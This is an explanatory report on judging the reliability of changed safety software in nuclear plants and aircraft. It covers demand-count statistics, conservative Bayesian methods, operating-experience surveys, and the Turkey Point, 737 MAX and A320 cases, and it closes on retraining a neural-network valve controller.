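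A qualitative assessment depends on the same estimates, but nobody writes them down. Two engineers may both conclude from a supplier's records that failure is "much less likely" than a single relay failure, even though one expects a hundred times as many faults as the other.

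## How much failure-free operation is enough, and does it carry over to a new version?

In the NRC study's network, the estimated chance of failure depended more on service records than on process ratings. Failure-free operation is direct evidence about failures, and an engineer can use a short formula to calculate how much of it is needed for a program that stays the same.

### Counting failure-free demands

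Suppose the new timing relay's firmware fails on a proportion p of demands. If the demands are independent, it handles n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineer needs a run of successes so long that a program as bad as p would rarely achieve it. To claim with confidence C that the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below p, she needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, which gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

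At 95 per cent confidence, this is about 3/p demands. The last column below shows how long a relay would take to meet that many at one demand a month.

| PFD claimed to be below | Demands at 95% confidence | Demands at 99% confidence | Years at one a month (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 25,000 |

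A 95 per cent confidence level means that a program whose probability of failure on demand is exactly p has at most a one in 20 chance of passing the test. It doesn't give the probability that this particular relay is good enough, because that also depends on what the engineer knew beforehand.

In the earlier invented figures, existing common causes stop both relays on about one demand in 10,000. A software fault will usually stop both new relays too, so showing from operation alone that software failures are no more common than these would take 30,000 failure-free demands, or 2,500 years at one plant. Some regulators have set stricter limits. An older Finnish requirement, quoted in a report from STUK, Finland's nuclear safety authority, limited failures of a reactor's emergency shutdown to fewer than one in 100,000 demands.

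Plants can pool their records. A hundred plants with the same relay, each with one demand a month, would record 30,000 demands in 25 years. But the two relays at each plant count only once if they meet the same conditions at the same moment, because the second adds no new test.

A single failure raises the number of demands needed to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2,995 to about 4,740. In practice, the setback is usually greater, because the maker fixes the fault and the plant then runs a different program with no operating record of its own.

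For the formula to hold, the test demands must also come from the operational profile, the mix of conditions that real demands bring, and somebody must notice every failure. If technicians restart the freezing relay before each monthly test, it will pass all 2,995 tests and still freeze after 49.7 days of continuous power. If 3,000 tests consist of 300 sets of conditions tried ten times each, a program that always responds the same way to the same conditions has faced only 300 different demands, which support a claim of 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000.

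### Where testing runs out

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that engineers could not measure the reliability of the most critical software by testing it. A common target in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this at 95 per cent confidence takes about three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 computers running side by side. Butler and Finelli also examined models that extrapolate from the failures found during debugging, and concluded that these did not solve the problem either.

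Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, published the same year, reached a similar limit using Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. An assessor who knows nothing about a program might treat every PFD between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n demands without failure, she should give the program a probability of (n + 1)/(2n + 1) of handling the next n without failure, which is barely more than one half when n is large. Ten years without failure therefore justify little better than even odds on another ten. To be nearly certain about a period much longer than the test, an assessor must have had good reasons for confidence before the test began.

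According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at safety integrity level 4, but also recognises that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

Nuclear protection functions usually have easier targets than aircraft controls, because they act only on demand and often have backups. An automated test rig can run 3,000 or even 30,000 demands. If a target requires more than that, the assessor has to decide how much weight to give other evidence, such as a proof, a simple design or a well-run development process.

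### Starting from a cautious belief

Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible range of the PFD (probability of failure on demand). Few engineers could justify one. An engineer may have grounds to be 90 per cent sure that a program meets its design target, but none for saying how the other 10 per cent divides between missing the target slightly and missing it badly. If she picks a prior for convenience, it will include beliefs she doesn't hold.

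Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this. Researchers at City St George's, University of London, and their colleagues have been developing it since 2011. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst result for the claim.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, describe an assessor who wants 95 per cent confidence that a system fails on fewer than one run in 100 million. Before observing any runs, she is 90 per cent confident that the system meets a design target a hundred times stricter. She needs 75.5 million failure-free runs, whereas the classical formula requires about 300 million.

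The same calculation for the relay, with a limit p of 1 in 1,000 and a design target ε of 1 in 100,000, goes as follows:

1. The worst prior puts the 90 per cent exactly at ε, the least reliable value that the stated belief allows.
2. It puts the other 10 per cent just above p. A relay there breaks the limit but is good enough to survive many tests. A much worse relay would soon give itself away.
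3. The odds that the relay is acceptable therefore start at 9 to 1. For 95 per cent confidence they must reach 19 to 1.
4. Each clean demand multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/(1 − p), which is about 1.00099. Getting from 9 to 19 takes 755 demands.

This is a quarter of the classical 2,995, but it would still take 63 years at one demand a month. The saving also depends heavily on the initial belief. An engineer who starts out 70 per cent confident needs 2,118 demands, and one who starts at 50 per cent needs 2,973, which is almost no saving. Someone has to justify the initial 90 per cent confidence, and the experts in the NRC study would have found that hard to do from process evidence, because they disagreed widely about defect density.

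The worst-case prior depends on the claim being assessed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives the worst-case chance that a program will handle its next m demands, after any number of past successes and failures. For the engineer who is 90 per cent sure that the relay meets the design target, the worst-case chance that it handles 1,000 demands in a row is 89 per cent before any tests. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case chance for the next 1,000 rises to 96 per cent. The worst-case prior now places her doubt at a PFD of about 1 in 1,400, where the relay has a fair chance of surviving the first 1,000 demands but failing in the next 1,000.

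These calculations still assume demands are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao extended the method to assessors who doubt this. According to Salako and Muhammad, such work shows that even small departures from independence can significantly affect the result. This matters for any plant whose monthly tests closely resemble each other.

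### What the old version's record supports

When the maker issues new firmware, the old version may already have handled thousands of demands without failure. People in several industries use such records informally. American medical-device rules allow simpler approval of a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before.

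Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what this reasoning can support. In their model, a new system B replaces an old system A, doing the same job in the same environment. The assessor states two beliefs:

P(PFD of A ≤ p_A) = 1 − α

P(PFD of B ≤ PFD of A) = c

Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − α, usually from the old version A's service record, that A's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is at most p_A. She also has confidence c that the new version B is no worse than A. If c is greater than α, the probability that both statements are true is at least c − α, and when both are true, B's PFD is also at most p_A. Before any tests, the worst case for the remaining probability is that B fails on every demand.

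In one example, the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old system fails on at most one demand in 1,000 and 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse. The remaining doubts of 1 and 10 per cent add up to 11 per cent, so the worst-case average PFD of the new system is 0.11. An excellent record and strong confidence in the replacement are therefore not enough on their own to rule out an average of about one failure in nine demands.

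Tests on the new system improve this quickly at first, as the middle column shows. In the last column, the assessor also gives the old system a 50 per cent chance of being perfect (never failing).

| Failure-free tests of the new system | Worst-case average PFD | With a 50% chance that the old system is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00036 |
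| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.000037 |

Ten failure-free tests are enough to make it very implausible that the system fails all the time. After that, the middle column stays at 1 in 1,000 however many more tests the system passes, because the assessor has said only that the old system is no worse than 1 in 1,000 and that the new one is no worse than the old. Both may be exactly 1 in 1,000.

Allowing for perfection removes the floor, because if the old system is perfect and the new one is no worse, the new one must be perfect too. The sum of c and the probability that the old system is perfect must exceed 1, because otherwise there may be no chance that both beliefs are true. Exhaustive tests or a proof might support a belief in perfection for a simple relay, but a 50 per cent chance of perfection would be hard to defend for a large program. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection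 of a software-based system* (2018) considers the operating experience of earlier, similar systems as support for such a belief.

Littlewood and colleagues also considered an assessor who can state a complete distribution for the old system's PFD, with an average of about 1 in 1,000. If she is only 90 per cent sure that the new system is no worse, 100,000 failure-free tests bring the worst-case average down to 1.14 in 10,000. Under the classical formula, about 40,000 tests would support a claim at that level with 99 per cent confidence. If she is certain that the new system is no worse, 100,000 tests bring the average down to 2.6 in 100,000, a level that would take about 175,000 tests under the classical formula. The comparison is rough because an average and a confidence limit are different quantities, but it suggests that an assessor with real doubts about a new version may do better to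 rely on tests of that version alone than to combine them with the old system's record.

### Why the old record makes a poor starting point

An engineer may be certain that the new version is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues show that using her beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one is still optimistic, even though it seems cautious because it gives the new version no credit for being better.

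Suppose the old program is equally likely to be perfect or to fail on one demand in ten. The engineer applies the same belief to the new program, which then passes 100 tests. A program that fails on one demand in ten would almost never pass them all, so she concludes that the new one is almost certainly perfect, with an average PFD of about 1 in 380,000.

But suppose the developers did improve the program, so that the bad version now fails on one demand in 100 instead of one in ten. The bad version then has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 tests. After 100 clean tests, there is still a 27 per cent chance that the program is bad, and the average PFD is about 1 in 370. Clean tests should therefore reassure the engineer far less than before, because the improvement has made any faults harder to find.

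The effect is smaller in the paper's own example, where the old system's PFD follows a smooth distribution. After 100,000 failure-free tests, the shortcut gives an average PFD of about 1 in 112,000, while the worst case is about 1 in 38,000. The shortcut can therefore still understate the PFD about threefold, even when the engineer is right that the new version is no worse.

The value of c is also hard to establish. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on it. For a bug fix, an assessor could look at how often similar fixes had made a program less reliable. The operating-system study of incorrect fixes gives a rough idea of that rate, although an incorrect fix does not always reduce reliability. Even a component that is clearly better by its own specification can make the whole system worse if the specification misdescribes what the system needs.

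The same mathematics applies when the program is unchanged but its environment changes. The assessor then needs confidence that the new environment is no more likely to make the program fail than the old one. The engineers who reused an inertial platform from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5 wrongly believed this.

### When more old experience makes matters worse

The 2021 paper by Salako and colleagues extends the model from averages to confidence limits. It also turns up an odd result, which the relay can illustrate. Suppose an engineer is 90 per cent sure, for each firmware version, that its PFD is at most 1 in 100,000. She is 95 per cent sure that the new version is no worse than the old. She wants 95 per cent confidence that the new version's PFD is below 1 in 1,000. With these invented beliefs, their formula gives the following:

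| Failure-free demands on the old version | Failure-free demands needed on the new version |
|---|---|
| 0 | 755 |
| 1 | 812 |
| 1,000 | 439 |
| 4,600 | 169 |
| 10,000 | 214 |
| 100,000 | 1,122 |

A moderate record of 4,600 failure-free demands on the old version reduces the testing the new version needs to less than a quarter of what it would need with no old record. But a record of just one success slightly increases the testing needed, and a very long record also raises it above what would be needed with no record.

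Both effects arise from possibilities that the engineer's stated beliefs do not rule out. She allows a 10 per cent chance that the old version misses its target of 1 in 100,000. The worst prior assigns half of that 10 per cent to a case in which the old version always fails and the new one is good. This fits her beliefs because a version that is "no worse" may be much better. One success of the old version eliminates that case, which removes some of her initial confidence in the new version. She also allows a 5 per cent chance that the new version is worse than the old. The worst prior assigns this 5 per cent to a case in which the old version is perfect and the new one narrowly misses the limit. As the old version's failure-free record grows, a perfect old version becomes more probable relative to one that fails on one demand in 100,000, and so does the case in which the new version is inadequate.

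Few engineers would believe that an outstanding old version makes a mediocre successor more likely, and Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to the idea. They answer that nothing the engineer has stated rules it out. She can look for evidence that supports a more detailed belief, for example that the new version is just as likely to be an improvement whether the old one was good or bad. In their examples, this belief reduces the testing needed after a very long old record, although the requirement still rises eventually. She may not simply choose whichever form of belief gives the most favourable answer.

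The odd result comes partly from extreme caution, and an assessor could reasonably find the worst case too pessimistic to use directly. The result is still a useful check on informal arguments. If an engineer cites a huge operating record for the old version, a reviewer can ask why it should apply to the new one, because the size of the record alone doesn't show that it does.

### "Proven in use" and "substantially similar"

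Regulators and standards bodies set conditions on when past operation counts as evidence. IEC 61508 lets developers rely on past service if a component is "proven in use". As Salako and colleagues describe the rule, the record must come from an identical system under identical conditions, so the good behaviour of a slightly different version does not count. They call the objection that this is too strict "not unreasonable". A small change can ruin a program's reliability but rarely does, so the old version's record is still relevant, though weaker, evidence.

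The NRC is more flexible. Its 2018 supplement requires the earlier equipment and software to have an architecture, design conditions and modes of operation "substantially similar" to those of the proposed system. Analysts need to know, for example, what surroundings the equipment worked in and whether it ran continuously. Whether it ran continuously can greatly change the size of the record. A relay on standby for ten years accumulates 87,600 hours of service but only 120 monthly demands, and those hours are weak evidence about faults that appear only when a pump has to start.

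The NRC also wants analysts to identify which features protected the earlier equipment from common-cause failure, and to consider including them in the new design. If the relays with the good record had independent watchdogs, the watchdogs may explain part of that record. The NRC warns that operating experience can be hard to use for custom software, software in limited use, and software that users configure.

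Suppose 100 plants have used version 2.0 of the relay's firmware for five years, with one demand a month at each and no failures. Those 6,000 demands support a PFD below 1 in 2,000 at 95 per cent confidence. Another plant now wants to install version 2.1, in which the maker has changed ten lines. The strict reading of IEC 61508 excludes the 6,000 demands as evidence for version 2.1, while the NRC's guidance allows them but gives no method for deciding how much to discount them. Operating experience can usually make up for weakness in the other two factors, so an engineer who applies no discount could base most of her case on the record of version 2.0, which the plant is not going to install.

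A new version can also be similar to the old one and still be worse. If the ten new lines add the 32-bit millisecond counter, version 2.1 has the same architecture, design conditions and modes of operation as version 2.0 and would probably pass the NRC's test, but it would freeze after 49.7 days. The licensee therefore needs evidence about the change itself, such as an analysis showing which functions the new lines can affect and tests aimed at those functions. This evidence would justify a high value of c, even if nobody writes the number down.

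This weakness is more serious because NEI and EPRI require a likelihood "much lower" than that of single failures. If the old version's record supports a failure probability of 1 in 2,000 and no lower, the replacement model can never bring the worst case for the new version below 1 in 2,000. If single relays fail on one demand in 1,000, that worst case is only half the relays' failure rate.

### Testing the new version afresh

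A plant can avoid much of this difficulty by testing the new version on many simulated demands. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues tried this for the NRC in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* (2017). They tested a digital control system at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. The system controls an experimental water loop and sends a trip signal to shut down the reactor if conditions in the loop become unsafe.

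The researchers used the reactor's risk model to find accident sequences in which the system would have to act. They drew a sample of test cases from these sequences and used 13 probabilistic models to vary details such as the timing and the way components failed. RELAP5, a program that simulates the flow of water and heat, then calculated how the loop's temperature, pressure and flow would change in each case. An automated rig fed the resulting signals to the control system and recorded whether and when it sent a trip signal.

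None of the 10,000 test cases triggered a fault in the digital logic or a random hardware failure. One apparent failure did not recur when the testers repeated the test, and they attributed it to the test equipment. A few trips came early or late, probably because of inaccuracy in the modules that convert analogue signals.

Ten thousand tests without a failure support a PFD below 3 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence, according to the demand-count formula. If the unexplained event was a real failure, the limit rises to 4.7 in 10,000. The researchers had a reasonable explanation for it, but software faults that depend on timing can also be hard to reproduce, so a cautious assessor might quote both figures.

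The limit applies to the whole mix of accidents in the sample. The researchers point out that different accidents exercise different parts of a protection system's logic, so its failure probability may differ between them. If only a tenth of the cases represented one kind of accident, the tests would support a weaker limit of 3 in 1,000 for that kind. The researchers also treated the system as a black box, which lets the tests catch hardware, software and communication failures, but only those triggered by the simulated conditions. The tests would miss accidents left out of the risk model and faults that appear only after weeks of continuous running.

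A plant that gets one demand a month would take more than 800 years to accumulate 10,000 demands. Once engineers have a test rig, they can run another 10,000 cases on every new version, so they carry over their knowledge of the demands rather than the old program's failure-free record. They should draw new cases from the same operational profile each time. If developers have corrected a program until it passes a fixed set of cases, passing that set again is weak evidence that it will handle other demands correctly.

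## What has happened to changed safety software in service?

A test rig can reproduce only the conditions its builders thought of. Plants and aircraft encounter other conditions, so engineers also study what went wrong after changed software entered service. Researchers have counted failures of digital equipment in nuclear plants since the 1990s, and investigators have examined a few failures closely enough to find the mistaken judgement that led to them.

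### Surveys of digital failures

The newest count is the NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, published in June 2026. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory prepared it from the event reports that American plants must send to the NRC after certain failures, and from an industry database, run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, that also covers less serious problems. They also reviewed earlier surveys, including EPRI's 2008 study of common-cause failures.

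| Survey | Digital events | Share due to software | Recorded effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, US plants, 1990–1993 | 79 | 38% | In a later breakdown of 62 events, 24 triggered equipment unnecessarily and 7 caused a loss of monitoring or control |
| EPRI, US plants, 1987–2006 | 322 | No overall figure | 104 involved a defect common to several channels, but no safety system failed completely from a common cause |
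| Brookhaven National Laboratory, US plants, 2005–2016 | 97 | No overall figure | 18 were potential or confirmed common-cause failures |
| Idaho, NRC event reports, 2016–2023 | 43 | 47% | 19 shut down a reactor |
| Idaho, industry database, 1997–2023 | 636 | 28%, including some events that also involved hardware | More than half affected radiation monitors or plant computers |

EPRI's result is the most relevant to a "sufficiently low" finding. Of its 322 events, 49 were in safety-related systems. Software design was a minor cause of these, behind hardware failures, human errors and poor procedures. EPRI found only one software fault that could have disabled a whole safety system. The fault was in an automatic self-test and might have blocked the signals for emergency cooling. EPRI concluded that operators could have started the equipment by hand.

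Of the 49 safety-related events, 27 (55 per cent) involved a defect that the redundant channels shared, compared with 28 per cent of events in other systems. The share is higher because safety systems contain more identical copies, so it doesn't imply that they are badly designed. Shared defects were common, but triggers that turned them into complete failures were rare.

Of the 20 software events in Idaho's count of NRC reports, nine came from errors in design or modelling, one from a poor procedure, and ten from wrong logic settings, configuration values or setpoints. An engineer who reviewed only the program's code could have missed those ten.

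The European Clearinghouse, which analyses plant events for European regulators, selected 25 events from 2013 to 2018 for close study. One involved relays in the controls of emergency diesel generators. The plant discovered that the relays contained software only years after installing them, so nobody could have judged the likelihood of a software common-cause failure before then.

From 2005 to 2011, the COMPSIS project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency collected international reports of failures in computer-based safety equipment. It gathered too few to calculate failure rates, and the agency moved the work into its broader project on common-cause failures.

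### What the counts leave out

The number of NRC event reports that involved digital equipment rose from five in 2016 to eight in 2023, while the total number of reports fell from 364 to 144. The digital share rose about fourfold, from 1.4 to 5.6 per cent, mostly because the total fell. Had the total stayed at 364, the digital share in 2023 would have been 2.2 per cent.

Even the rise from five to eight may not mean that digital equipment became less reliable, because the researchers did not know how many digital systems the plants had installed. If the number of systems doubled, the failure rate per system fell. For standby equipment, an analyst would also need the number of demands on it. EPRI found too few recorded demands on safety systems for useful statistics. It also warned that event reports are skewed, since plants report the failures of digital feedwater controls but rarely document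 the shutdowns those controls prevented.

Some failures are never counted. The Idaho and Brookhaven researchers began by searching for words such as "digital" and "software", so they would have missed a report that said only that a pump did not start. Reports also often lack a cause, which was unknown for 61 per cent of software events and 88 per cent of hardware events in the industry database. An NRC-sponsored study of seven databases, *Investigation digital instrumentation and control system failure modes*, also found that the data were generally not good enough for its purposes. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) still names limited experience and inconsistent classification as reasons the reliability of digital systems is hard to quantify.

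Inconsistent definitions may explain why EPRI found one potential software failure of a whole safety system while Brookhaven found 18 potential or confirmed common-cause failures. Brookhaven's examples include a hardware failure and a wrong torque value that stopped containment isolation valves from closing, neither of which is a software fault.

Latent faults are the most serious omission. Four emergency load sequencers at one Florida plant had the same serious software fault during the period covered by the NRC's survey, 1990 to 1993. The survey could not include the fault because nobody discovered it until November 1994.

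### Turkey Point: a fault in the self-test

Florida Power & Light put new load sequencers into service at its two Turkey Point reactors in the autumn of 1991, two per reactor and one per train. They were much like the example sequencer that NEI and EPRI later described, with industrial programmable controllers, fairly simple timing logic and built-in self-tests. An independent verifier had checked the logic, and the supplier and the plant had tested the equipment.

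The self-test simulated 15 situations in turn, such as a loss of coolant combined with a loss of outside power. In the version that was running in 1994, each simulation lasted an hour and a full cycle took 16 hours. If a real emergency signal arrived, the sequencer was supposed to abandon the test and start the pumps. The company explained in its report to the NRC, *Design Defect in Safeguards Bus Sequencer Test Logic* (1995), why this sometimes failed:

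1. In five of the simulations, the test signal switched on an inhibit, which held back the commands that start equipment.
2. A real signal for emergency cooling arrived at least 15 seconds into the simulation, while outside power was still available.
3. The sequencer cancelled the test signal, as intended.
4. A latch in the logic then used the real signal to keep the inhibit switched on, so the equipment did not start.

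According to NRC inspectors (1994), the latch was meant to let operators reset the emergency signal after an accident with a loss of power, without stopping equipment they still needed. The designer mistakenly applied it to accidents without a loss of power as well.

For an accident of that second kind at its own reactor, each sequencer was blocked for four hours in every 16. A reactor's two sequencers would both be blocked a sixteenth of the time if their test cycles were unrelated and a quarter of the time if the cycles ran in step, either of which is far too often to count as "sufficiently low".

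The company had relied on process quality, particularly independent verification and testing. Neither the designer nor the verifier saw how the test logic interacted with the inhibit. The testers did not try a real signal during every step of the self-test, so they had no evidence about the combination that mattered. Consultants the company hired afterwards criticised a plan that "relied almost completely on testing" and recommended more analysis of the requirements and design.

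Engineers had several later chances to find the fault:

- **December 1991.** An output relay failed because the self-test, which then moved to a new step every three minutes, was wearing the relays out. The company switched the self-test off, lengthened each step to an hour and switched it on again in 1992 and 1993. This change solved the problem of wear and left the latch as it was.
- **August 1992.** Hurricane Andrew cut off outside power, and all four sequencers worked. But the self-test was off at the time, and the fault did not affect losses of power anyway.
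- **May 1994.** A cooling pump failed to start after an accidental emergency signal. Engineers could not reproduce the failure and called it intermittent.

On November 3, 1994, another pump failed to start during a test. By that afternoon, engineers had worked out from the logic diagrams and an identical sequencer in the training centre that all four units were affected. They could then reproduce the May failure at will. The inspectors also criticised the company for responding too narrowly to an earlier NRC notice about a self-test problem with another plant's sequencer.

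In the textbook example, self-diagnostics are an advantage of the sequencer because they raise an alarm when hardware fails. At Turkey Point, the self-test did find hardware problems, but it also added software that could block a safety function. A watchdog timer would probably not have helped, because the processor was running normally but executing faulty logic. The company also had no service record to consult, because the supplier had not sold this sequencer to any other utility. In October 1991, the month the last two sequencers entered service, the company adopted a policy of choosing equipment with a proven record or testing a prototype first.

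The review that followed found two more errors. One could stop a containment spray pump from starting automatically if a pressure signal arrived within a 60-millisecond window. The company assumed that the signal could arrive at any time in a two-minute period, which gives a probability of 0.06/120, or one in 2,000. It compared this with the probability that both spray trains would fail for other reasons, about one in 400, and concluded that the error was not significant. This is a rare case where the second comparison in the definition of "sufficiently low" was made with actual numbers. As with the freezing relays, the calculation was possible only because the engineers already knew the fault.

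Engineers found the other error while verifying the corrections to the first two. It involved a half-second window after a loss of power and, in some circumstances, could affect all four sequencers.

The danger from the original fault depended on whether operators could start emergency cooling in time. In November 1994, the company's first evaluation found a potential for core damage after a large pipe break, even if operators stepped in. By July 1995, after further analysis, it expected no core damage if they started emergency cooling within four minutes. In simulator exercises without a loss of power, the slowest of six crews needed three minutes and 15 seconds to start all the equipment. The margin is thin, and the crews did the exercises two days after the fault was discovered, when they may have been unusually alert to it. The company estimated that the fault had raised the yearly probability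 of core damage by about 3 per cent. The risk to the public may therefore have been modest, but only because operators could start the equipment themselves if the sequencers failed to.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: a function that outgrew its assessment

Boeing also relied on people as the backup when it designed the 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail.

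MCAS was originally designed to work only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when both acceleration and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) were high. It could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests revealed a similar handling problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS by removing the acceleration condition and raising the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, and if the pilots moved the stabiliser back, MCAS could act again five seconds later.

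Aircraft makers rate each possible failure by its consequences, and the rating determines how unlikely the failure has to be. A "major" failure is allowed to happen about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" one must not happen more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as major, and kept that rating after expanding MCAS. The major rating allowed a design that depended on one sensor, which a catastrophic rating would have ruled out.

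The rating rested on the assumption that pilots would notice the movement within seconds, counter it and, if necessary, switch off the stabiliser's motor. Boeing tested this in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, found that the tests had only moved the stabiliser. They had not simulated a faulty sensor, which would also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. Pilots in the simulator therefore faced a much clearer problem than pilots in a real failure would.

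On October 28, 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave readings about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's written report left out the stall warning and the use of the cut-out switches. The next morning, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and lost control, and all 189 people on board died. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, after another false sensor reading, killing 157.

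In both accidents the software kept running, and MCAS did what its specification required with the reading it received, so tests against the specification would have passed. The mistake was to apply a judgement about a weak, rarely active function to a stronger one that could act repeatedly. The way the review was organised made this mistake harder to catch. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key certification engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not known about the revision, although the agency's flight-test staff had.

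A backup that works only if people quickly diagnose a confusing failure does not make the loss of an aircraft a one-in-a-billion event. Boeing might reasonably have argued that runaway stabilisers were a familiar emergency with a familiar remedy, and the first Lion Air crew to face the failure showed that the remedy could work. But after the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not correct the design. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction.

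The corrected software compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and never moves the stabiliser so far that pilots cannot counter it with the control column. These design attributes limit the effects of a wrong input regardless of how quickly a pilot diagnoses the problem.

### The Airbus A320: going back to the old version

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from the pilots. The crew diverted to Tampa, where about 15 people went to hospital. Airbus suspected one of the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers, which turn the pilots' or autopilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces. That computer was running a recent software version, L104.

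On November 28, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data needed by the flight controls. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and designers normally protect against this by checking or refreshing stored values. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive the same day, warning that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could load the aircraft's structure beyond its strength. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. For most aircraft, this meant reinstalling the previous software version, L103+.

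About 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service, were potentially affected. By December 1, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 were still waiting for the fix. Airbus and the airlines could withdraw the software this quickly because they knew which version each computer had and still had a version they trusted.

The explanation was preliminary, and the directive called the computer's malfunction only a possible contributing factor. Some space-weather specialists doubted that the sun was the cause, because solar radiation had not been unusually strong that day. A cosmic ray from outside the solar system could have had the same effect. This matters for judging likelihood because cosmic rays arrive all the time. If only intense solar storms could trigger the fault, airlines could avoid some of the risk by watching forecasts.

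If Airbus's assessment is right, L103+ and L104 reacted differently to the same hardware disturbance. A reviewer who compared only their flight-control functions might have found nothing wrong. The directive does not explain how Airbus judged L104 before release, so it would be unfair to blame a particular test or reviewer. But the change evidently affected more than the intended functions, and the pre-release assessment did not reveal this.

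The event was also an unusual shared failure, because thousands of aircraft had the same weakness. A particle strikes one computer, so it is unlikely to disable both computers on an aircraft at once, but one wrong command was enough to injure people. Backup computers protect an aircraft when one computer stops working, but they help less when a computer keeps working and sends a harmful command. The same concern applies to any large fleet that runs one version of a program, including driverless cars.

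Going back to L103+ was a judgement based on operating experience. Airlines had used the older version for longer, and regulators knew of no comparable event involving it. This evidence was strong because it came from identical software, which could not have been true for a new correction.

### Where the failures cluster

The three cases were chosen because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often changes fail. There is good evidence that many digital replacements have worked well. EPRI found no complete common-cause failure of a digital safety system in 20 years of American records. Enzinna and colleagues report that processors on their company's TELEPERM XS platform have run for a total of 250 million hours, in more than 60 reactors, without a software common-cause failure.

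That record comes from the manufacturer and counts each processor separately. If the processors worked in groups of four, the record would cover 62.5 million hours of group operation. With no failures in that time, the rate of joint failure would be below one in about 21 million hours, or 2,400 years, at 95 per cent confidence. This is strong evidence about the platform's operating system but, like EPRI's record for certified platforms, much weaker evidence about plant-specific logic.

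The known failures cluster around requirements, settings and later changes. Enzinna and colleagues cite an estimate that maintenance and updates after installation introduced about 36 per cent of failures in digital control equipment generally. In the European Clearinghouse's events, about 16 per cent of the problems arose in the requirements and another 13 per cent during modifications. Wrong settings caused half of Idaho's 20 recent software events. Two other faults fit this pattern: the one at Turkey Point lay in the interaction between a test mode and a safety function, and the one in the 737 MAX lay in an assumption that a later change had made false.

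For the two timing relays, a reviewer should therefore ask what happens if a real demand arrives during a self-test, who can alter the delay, and what the new version does after a voltage dip or a corrupted memory value. She should also find out whether anyone has given the relay additional work since the engineers last assessed its failures. She can spend less time on whether the firmware can count to ten seconds, because any acceptance test will show that. If a pump once failed to start for a reason nobody could reproduce, she should treat that as a possible software failure until someone has explained it.

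## Why is retraining a learned controller not a small change?

At Turkey Point, engineers could use logic diagrams to find the faulty latch and see what it affected. A neural network has no comparable diagram, so engineers cannot tell from the change itself what else retraining will alter.

If the maker of the timing relay corrects ten lines of firmware, an engineer can list the functions those lines affect and retest them. The list may be incomplete, because the lines share memory and processor time with the rest of the program, but a reviewer can check it.

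Now suppose a plant retrains the network that sets a feedwater valve from water level and steam flow. A small network for this job, with two hidden layers of 32 units each, has 1,185 parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The engineers add a few weeks of data from running at low power. Training then moves each parameter w in many small steps:

w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the average error over all the training data and η sets the size of the step. The extra data change L, and so they change nearly every parameter. For a small update, the valve command u at an input x changes by about

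Δu(x) ≈ Σ (∂u(x)/∂wᵢ) · Δwᵢ

Most parameters in this sum that shape the command at low steam flow also contribute to it at full flow, so a change meant for low power may also alter how the valve responds in conditions the new data did not cover.

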